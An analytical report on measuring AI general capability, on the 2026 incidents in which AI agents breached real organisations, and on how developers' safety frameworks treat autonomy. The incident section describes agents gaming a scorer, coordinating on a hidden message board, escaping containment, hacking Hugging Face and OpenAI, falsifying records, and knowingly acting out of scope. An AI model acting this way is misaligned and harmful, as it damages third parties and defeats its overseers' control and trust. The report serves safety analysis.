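For risk assessment, accurately predicting how models will perform is more useful than explaining a high percentage of the variation in their scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They used the weaker models to estimate how these components relate to success on more complex tasks, then predicted how the stronger models would do. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training compute.

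### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A model that ranks high in one area usually ranks high in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Benchmarks in the same category correlate at 0.79 and those in different categories at 0.68. The best-known index of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, summarises this common ranking. It used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

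The underlying method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* of

*Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),*

where *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models connect the tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

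The size of a gap in points is harder to interpret than the ranking. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as the step from 115 to 130, because the statistical model's assumptions determine the intervals. The index can support the claim that one model is more capable than another, but a ten-point rise doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger.

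Correlations between benchmarks also depend on how far apart the models were released. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. It gives METR's time horizons as an example of a measure that correlates highly with others partly for this reason, even though current models differ on it.

A second dimension in Epoch AI's data matters more for risk. According to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, some models are better at agentic tasks than their general level suggests but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. This dimension was only borderline significant. Still, network attacks and unattended operation are agentic tasks, while a novice in a laboratory may need a model that can interpret photographs, so two models with the same index value could be dangerous in different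 ways.

Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own domain. A low value for a model trained mainly for biology, for example, would be falsely reassuring. Comparing models with people is also difficult. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. An index value that matches expert performance on one test may not match it on another.

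### Is the general factor only a measure of scale?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the general factor may largely reflect model size, the number of values that training adjusts (parameters). Developers choose to build models of different sizes, and the larger ones do better on most tests. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, from logic puzzles to sarcasm detection. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors together. Model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

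To see how scale could create a general factor, suppose two tests correlate at *r* with each other, and at *a* and *b* with scale. Their correlation with scale held fixed is

*(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).*

In an invented example, two tests correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.95 and 0.93 with scale. With scale held fixed, the correlation between the tests falls to about 0.14, so nearly all of the apparent link between the two skills comes from scale. This result is sensitive to small errors. If the tests correlated at 0.92 instead of 0.90, the correlation with scale held fixed would be about 0.32.

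Kearns's real data are far less extreme. After he removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains some of the general factor in his sample, but a substantial correlation between tasks remains.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence several separate capabilities, which determine the scores. Three factors then replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. This model did better than standard factor analysis on two measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse on measures of absolute fit. When Kearns used it to predict results on tasks he had left out, its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on Ruan and colleagues' components, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p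 = 0.64).

His results also include evidence that the factor measures more than model size. When he replaced the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split in almost the same way even without the size term, so the split seems to come more from the curve than from size. When he predicted the left-out tasks from model size alone, the error was 3.56, more than twice that of the other two methods. If the general factor measured only size, size should have predicted the scores about as well.

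Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, however, because a developer can train a small model on more text. Training compute reflects both parameter count and the amount of training text. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.965 between training compute and general capability among base models, which developers have not yet tuned to answer users. Kearns's objection is therefore stronger for training compute than for parameter count.

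If scale drives both programming and virology scores, a high correlation between them doesn't show that both depend on a general skill that developers could hold back. But a company that trains a much larger model can still expect both scores to rise.

The prediction is less useful for models of similar scale. In the invented example, one test accounts for 81% of the variance in the other across all scales, but only about 2% among models of the same scale. With Kearns's average correlations, the figures are 41% and 23%. A general score is more useful for comparing a new large model with an old small one than for comparing two large models from rival companies.

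### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

Ren and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on dangerous subjects. They computed a general capability score for 26 chat models, the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with scores on a range of safety benchmarks, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They scored WMDP so that more correct answers gave a lower score. The table reverses the sign, so a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to answer more questions correctly.

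| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| Avoiding flattery of the user's views | −0.67 | −0.67 |

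Hazardous knowledge correlates with general capability about as strongly as the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between those sections of the two American college admissions tests, which are designed to measure much the same thing. Training compute predicts hazardous knowledge as well as general capability does, as we would expect if scale increases both.

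In this sample, a model's general capability score predicted its knowledge of dangerous subjects well but was a poor guide to whether it would disclose that knowledge. More capable models had much more of this knowledge and were, if anything, slightly easier to trick with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. Assessors today mostly need to compare models near the frontier, which are more alike. Suppose that general capability and hazardous biology knowledge correlate at 0.875 across all models, and that frontier models vary only a third as much in general capability as the full set does. If the relation is otherwise the same, the correlation among frontier models falls to about 0.52.

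This makes surprises more common. If scores follow a bell curve, a model in the full set with average general capability has about a 2% chance of scoring at least one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the mean on hazardous knowledge. Among frontier models alone, the chance is about 12%. A developer that releases several models a year could expect to see such a case before long.

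Ren and colleagues' correlations also concern knowledge, while an attack requires practical skill. Results on practical tests can differ even within one subject. OpenAI's models did better relative to people on virology troubleshooting than on ordinary laboratory protocols, and GPT-6 Astra was much better at network attacks than at evasion. Using separate factors for biology and cybersecurity wouldn't solve this problem, because the differences are within each subject. Researchers would need correlations for tests like these, among models of similar capability, to extend the predictive claim to practical danger.

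### Knowledge, refusals and willingness

Misuse through an ordinary chat service depends on a model's refusals as well as its knowledge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three stages of such misuse separately for 12 commercial models, using chemical and biological questions. Multiple-choice questions tested each model's knowledge. An automated attacker tested its defence by trying over several turns to get past its refusals. The harm score measured how usable its dangerous answers were when it complied.

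Correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and models with strong defence gave no less usable answers when they did comply. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, while defence moved in different directions and harm scores varied by no more than 8.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Jin and colleagues read the correlations as evidence that the three are distinct. This reading is tentative because they tested only 12 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.557 runs from about zero to 0.86, so the true correlation could be nearly as strong as those Ren and colleagues found. The AI judge scored harm 18.4 points higher on average than human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models. For the same reason, the narrow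 band of harm scores is weak evidence that newer models' answers are no more dangerous. Jin and colleagues also tried the method on cybersecurity, but they tested only three models, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

The defence scores partly measure the companies' services. Some providers run filters outside the model that silently drop requests, and Jin and colleagues recorded drop rates as high as 78.6%. A company can add or remove a filter without changing the model itself. Somebody who steals the weights avoids the filter and may be able to train away the refusals. General capability is therefore a better guide to the danger from a stolen model than from the public service, because the thief has access to whatever knowledge the model contains.

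Willingness to act seems even less connected to general capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag and colleagues) reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. The benchmark supplies the harmful tool, so a weak model could misbehave as easily as a strong one. This design isolates willingness well, but it can't show whether capability and willingness are also unrelated when a model has to find the harmful option itself.

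In Ren and colleagues' sample, more capable models flattered users more, which is less reassuring than no relation would be. The more capable models also did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harm to others, with a correlation of −0.50 between general capability and the safety score. The two studies used different models and tested different behaviour, and developers have changed how they train models since 2024. But neither study gives a reason to expect better behaviour from a model with a higher general score.

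### Cyber skills and the general trend in 2026

In 2026, cyber skills appear to have moved ahead of general capability. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's roughly 15 cyber benchmarks, and the newest models also beat the earlier trend on AISI's tests. Meanwhile, the general index grew at close to its usual rate. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI put that rate at about 14 points a year since September 2024. On Epoch AI's September page for GPT-6 Astra, the model scores 167 points, up from GPT-5's 150 points 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

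At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead equals about eight points, nearly half the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. The confidence interval for the lead, 3 to 13 months, corresponds to roughly 4 to 15 points. An assessor who used the index's trend to forecast when models would reach a given level of cyber skill could therefore have predicted a date more than half a year too late.

A single general factor could still explain some sudden jumps. Suppose a test of exploits has a difficulty of 160 and a steep curve, with *a* = 0.5. A model at 155 points would score 8% and a model at 165 would score 92%, and models would gain those 10 points in less than nine months of ordinary progress. This could help explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in Firefox. It is a less convincing explanation for a lead across 15 benchmarks, which are unlikely to share the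 same difficulty and steep curve.

Mythos Preview may also have been unusually capable in general for its release date. To separate this from a specific gain in hacking, researchers should compare its cyber scores with those predicted from its own index value, not those expected in April 2026. They would also have to leave cyber tests out of the index, or it would partly contain what it is meant to predict. This is a practical concern because Epoch AI keeps adding tests. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions 22 new benchmarks over two months, including some on cybersecurity, and seven of the latest additions feed into the index.

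If a gap remained, it could come from the specific part *s* in the factor equation, which direct training on security would raise. A lead from such training would be mostly confined to hacking. The gap could also come from the second dimension in Epoch AI's data, since a model that is unusually good at agentic work should do well at long attacks even if its general index is ordinary. In that case, the model would also lead on other agentic tasks, such as keeping a service running unattended.

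*One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses a method that could help distinguish these explanations. It leaves out one benchmark at a time and compares how well a single index and several factors predict the missing scores. Researchers could do the same for cyber and biology tests, using only models released within a few months of each other so that differences in scale don't dominate. If the single index predicted the missing scores with small errors, and about as well as several factors did, assessors could trust it to compare frontier models with each other as well as large models with small ones.

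## What part did general skills play in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations, mostly during tests that should have kept them contained. The records of these incidents show how the agents combined general and specialised skills against real targets, but they are little help in estimating how often agents behave this way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses for public models to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

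The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one left a request for help where others could read it, and this grew into a message board. Agents also gained internet access. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and the company noticed on 19 July.

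Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered around 17,600 actions by the attackers in its own reconstruction, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

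The two main accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The second explanation better fits the fact that most agents already had the hidden text they needed. They had got it by cheating and expected the scorer to check for that. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

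### General skills and hacking skills

| Ability | What the agents did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Kept working on tasks that no model had solved | General |
| Research | Studied the benchmark's paper and code, and ran experiments on the scorer | General |
| Division of labour | Assigned work, shared tools and agreed on signals to stop or wait | General |
| Enlisting others | Pressed agents with little budget left to risk their own runs for the group | General |
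| Recovery | Set up a new message board days after OpenAI had cleared the first | General |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Used unknown flaws in software at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Cyber-specific |
| Moving through a network | Spread from one Hugging Face server to others | Cyber-specific |
| Concealment | Falsified small parts of their own records, mostly as tests | Both |

AI agents needed only general skills to create a message board. OpenAI's technical report traces the first such board to training runs in May, on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent couldn't reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried and failed to get online by attacking a shared service. Four days later, an agent left a note asking others to upload a protein data file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using access that OpenAI had given them for another purpose.

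But the agents couldn't have run commands on Hugging Face's servers without finding and exploiting flaws. A model with the same persistence but no hacking skill would probably have reached only the message board and the exposed accounts.

Hacking skill alone would probably not have caused the incident either, because an agent that could solve its task had little reason to look elsewhere. The trouble started when agents kept trying after their hacking skill proved insufficient. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved, which means that agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

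Persistence is partly a capability and partly a propensity. An agent that could work for days but stopped to report a broken task would have had the same capability without causing an incident. Kwa and colleagues had found that o1 often gave up too early, whereas these agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI, some pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. If a benchmark rewards only finished tasks, risky persistence can score as well as useful persistence.

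It is less clear how much the division of labour contributed. One agent found the working login details and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and another was the first to run commands there, so a few capable agents might have managed the break-in without hundreds of helpers. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones in its research on cheating that a single long-running agent probably couldn't have reached. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But the agents also got in each other's way, and the investigators couldn't tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted.

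The quality of the research was uneven too. Hundreds of agents spent days building tools and running clever experiments to get round a check they wrongly assumed existed. In AI research more generally, agents have also been better at carrying out a project than at judging whether it makes sense.

Comparing the two models suggests that training mattered as well as ability. They were of comparable scale, but the internal model drove the attack. It had trained during weeks when agents could reach an earlier message board and the internet, and OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The training also reinforced the cheating. The comparison is rough, however, because it lacks the number of agents running each model and the models' separate scores on hacking tests.

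### The other intrusions

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Dossier, a newsletter critical of the alarm over AI agents, describes two similar cases in *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company during a test, and an OpenAI model compromised an outside institution's website. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access.

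The Dossier traces all five cases to one testing partner, Irregular, which also measured evasion for OpenAI. An Irregular spokesperson said the cases "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular has an interest in playing the cases down, but if the statement is accurate, they are weaker evidence of advanced hacking than the Hugging Face incident. They are also weaker evidence of a propensity to break rules. The Dossier argues that the Claude models were following their instructions in an exercise that nobody had properly contained.

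Even on that reading, the models failed to work out that their targets were real. This was a failure in choosing targets, which hacking tests rarely measure. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. In their reasoning, the agents cited the usefulness of the research and a general inclination to help their peers. Platformer reports that the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting a human.

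Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the national healthcare database. He also complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell his government. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* puts the delay at 84 days and describes the target more narrowly, as non-public files on the Medicare Statistics portal. The two descriptions suggest very different levels of harm. Neither establishes which skills the agent needed, and opening unprotected files takes much less skill than defeating a working defence.

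In some incidents, general skills were enough to cause trouble with little hacking, but not to get into a defended system. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks and posed as one of its administrators. AI Central reports that an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about a murder to a website for unsolved cases in Philadelphia, where a spam filter caught it.

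Common Dreams reports that Google has also disclosed incidents. The article doesn't describe what Google's Gemini models did, so it doesn't show which skills mattered.

### Opportunity and propensity

In each of the intrusions during cyber tests, the agents had instructions to attack something, ran with fewer safeguards than public models, and could reach the internet because of an error or a failed barrier. The AI Security Institute's July runs also combined reduced safeguards with internet access, but that access was deliberate. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the same models with the same skills would have been much less likely to cause the incident in ordinary use, though these safeguards would offer little protection if somebody stole the weights.

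*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asks whether the leading companies have crossed a shared capability threshold. Models from several companies breached real systems within a few months, which fits that idea, but a shared testing partner and similar test conditions could also explain the cluster. The models must have been capable of what they did, though they may have had that capability for some time before anyone gave them the opportunity to use it.

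Rates of misbehaviour differ enormously with the circumstances. Anthropic found its three cases among 141,006 interactions in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time of the attack quickly joined in. These figures count different things, and Anthropic's depends on how well its search worked, but a gap this large suggests that a single misbehaviour rate for a model would mean little. An agent with an impossible task and hundreds of peers already taking part is in a very different position from one that only has an internet connection.

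The message board also made rare behaviour matter more. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a board, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so, and the rest would only have to find it. A test with a few hundred separate runs would probably miss behaviour this rare, and it couldn't show how other agents would respond.

When a person directs the attack, the model's own propensity matters less. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the US Senate about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an AI system pointed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed despite the system's speed and persistence, because the utility had changed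 its default passwords and the attacker had no other way in.

### METR's evidence to the Senate

Chris Painter, METR's president, testified at the same hearing on 30 September. His account matched the investigators' on how many agents used the board and joined the attack. But Liu reports that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while Wijk and colleagues wrote of tens of thousands. Painter described the hack as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal, to cheat on the test and hide the cheating.

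*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he also described problems that go beyond OpenAI. He said agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. They work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and which incidents occur.

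For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a pilot study of the agents they use internally. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report's main finding was that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to run without human knowledge or permission, which had not been true six months earlier. METR also documented 44 incidents of cheating, overreach and similar conduct, so the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been peculiar to one research model. But METR (2026) collected these incidents from public reports, private reports by companies and its own tests, so the count can't be used to tell how common such behaviour is or which company's models are worse.

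### Limits of the evidence

Most of these cases are public because a company chose to disclose them. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the results are not public, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused tangible harm. The published cases could be the most serious or just those that outsiders were likely to discover. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI had connected it to the test, and the research lab Transluce independently found evidence that apparent OpenAI agents had tried to hack the US Department of Education's website.

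The best investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

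Concealment is especially hard to judge from reported incidents, because agents that hid successfully would be missing from the record. OpenAI noticed the July activity 11 days after the first message, but the delay may reflect human decisions more than the agents' stealth. An alert on 27 June had already led staff to an earlier message board, and they decided not to stop the test. The known cases therefore can't show whether agents evade real defenders better or worse than Irregular's tests suggest.

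## How do developers' safety frameworks treat autonomy and other cross-domain capabilities?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed persistence and coordination as well as hacking skill. Most leading developers have a threshold for hacking in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. But they disagree about where general skills such as persistence and coordination belong in these frameworks.

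A developer can make a general ability, such as autonomy, its own risk category with its own tests and thresholds, but it then has to decide how much autonomy is too much without knowing how the model will be used. It can instead treat the ability as a factor that increases another risk, so that a model skilled at hacking needs stronger safeguards if it can also work unsupervised. A weaker option is to use the ability only as a trigger for further testing. Some developers leave general abilities out of their frameworks and rely on tests in each dangerous field.

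### OpenAI's 2023 autonomy category

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". It included autonomy because an autonomous model could help people run large-scale misuse operations that adapt and evade attempts to shut them down, and because a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of the company, improve itself or acquire resources.

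| Level | Model autonomy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes single actions when told to | Matches a low-quality article |
| Medium | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding on a practice project | Matches typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
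| Critical | Survives and replicates at a profit, or copies itself out past current security, or does AI research fully autonomously | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below in every category after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored High or below. An autonomy score above Medium could therefore block the release of a model that was poor at biology and hacking. OpenAI let any single category trigger its commitments because abilities in different domains may improve at different rates.

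The same reasoning counts against the autonomy scale itself, which ranks several different abilities as levels of one. Renting a server counts towards Medium, machine-learning research towards High, and earning enough to keep itself running towards Critical. An agent might learn to keep itself running before it could do any original research, and would then reach Critical without having met the definition of High. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

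### The 2025 split and its five criteria

In April 2025, OpenAI divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Long-range autonomy became a Research Category, as did autonomous replication and adaptation. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that realises a severe threat.

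This distinction matters in practice. OpenAI tests a model in the Tracked Categories before each major release and has to prepare safeguards for when it crosses a threshold. In the Research Categories, it promises to work on threat models and tests and to publish summaries where feasible, but it sets no High or Critical level. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

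| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody could feasibly put right |

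OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas where the company already has mature evaluations. OpenAI argued that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, and needs its own tests. The company thought the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough for the same scrutiny.

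OpenAI may place a capability in its research category because it needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. The second reason applies to many enabling capabilities, which cause harm indirectly. Criteria that require a path to severe harm within each capability area therefore favour subjects like biology over skills like planning, even if planning turns out to be the scarce input.

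In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that the split separated distinct threats but strongly disliked the demotion of long-range autonomy and replication. He thought autonomy was emerging too fast for that, and pointed to RepliBench, which came out the same week. RepliBench partly supports him, because its 20 evaluations made parts of replication measurable. But RepliBench also warns that success on all the parts wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, which helps OpenAI's case that the measurement was immature.

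*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable and welcomes the new research categories, one of which covers models that undermine their own safeguards. It cautions that people might find such behaviour hard to notice. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default, so testing without it could underestimate autonomy as well as specialised skills.

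OpenAI's definition of replication also has a gap, because it covers only agents that survive, acquire resources and cause severe harm without using abilities from the Tracked Categories. An agent that paid for its servers with freelance income could count, while one that ran on hacked servers would fall under cybersecurity. Theft is probably the cheaper way for a population of rogue agents to grow. OpenAI would still test the model's hacking ability, but that test doesn't show whether an agent can keep itself running for months afterwards.

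OpenAI sets specific thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At that level, OpenAI only has to strengthen security. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development, as it must at any Critical level.

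### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. It now relies on product rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and on investigations of influence operations. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

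OpenAI's argument is reasonable for propaganda. Its effects build up over many messages, other people can answer it, and damage to an election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The argument is weaker for persuasion as an enabling capability. If a model talks an employee into giving away a password, the severe harm comes from the attack that follows, which a ban on political campaigning would not prevent. OpenAI does include social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy, but that category has no threshold.

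The removal also meant that OpenAI no longer had to decide whether a model's persuasiveness had reached High. Under the old rule, it couldn't release a model that stayed at High after safeguards. The AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were more persuasive than random laypeople and champion debaters, which puts them above the Medium level of 2023. It is unclear whether they would have reached High, because no standard test measures the persuasiveness of a "country-wide change agent".

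OpenAI has since begun to cover manipulation again, in response to legal requirements. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber offence and weapons. It also defines severe harm much more broadly, counting any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

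OpenAI hasn't gone far with manipulation in the new document. It calls its approach exploratory, defines no tiers, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. For loss of control, OpenAI does define three tiers, though it calls those exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement:

| Tier | Skill | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
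| 2 | Does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert | Reliably evades many detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

Each tier combines skill with stealth, and a model can gain one without the other. If a model did expert work for days but monitors usually caught it, it would be too skilled for Tier 1 and not stealthy enough for Tier 2. GPT-6 Astra's scores for network attacks and evasion are similarly uneven.

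### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included an autonomy level much like the replication part of OpenAI's scale. It covered models that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of themselves on rented hardware. In February 2025 the company dropped that level and added two for what it called instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the lower one if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the higher one when monitoring its written reasoning is no longer enough to rule that out.

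The change moved attention from a model that has already escaped to one still working inside the company. Replication tests like RepliBench measure whether an agent can open accounts and rent machines. An agent that can already use the company's computers doesn't have to pass an identity check to get computing power, and the newer levels instead require tests of stealth and of what a model knows about its own situation.

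In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether the same general ability should have a threshold.

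Anthropic has given general autonomy a smaller role in its policy. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, counted early signs of self-replication as one way for a model to reach the level that required much stronger security. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and faster preparation but did not by itself require new safeguards, whereas reaching the separate thresholds for automated AI research did.

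Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026 and still includes a threshold for AI research, now set at a doubling of the company's pace. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would be close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, although the two companies use different baselines. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a developer "has not crossed its threshold" for AI research unless they know where that threshold is.

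The 2026 policy also made Anthropic's response to the same measured ability less definite. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the February update rolled back Anthropic's commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic's reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards. This reasoning applies most strongly to AI research, where a company that pauses may quickly fall behind.

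### Other companies in METR's comparison

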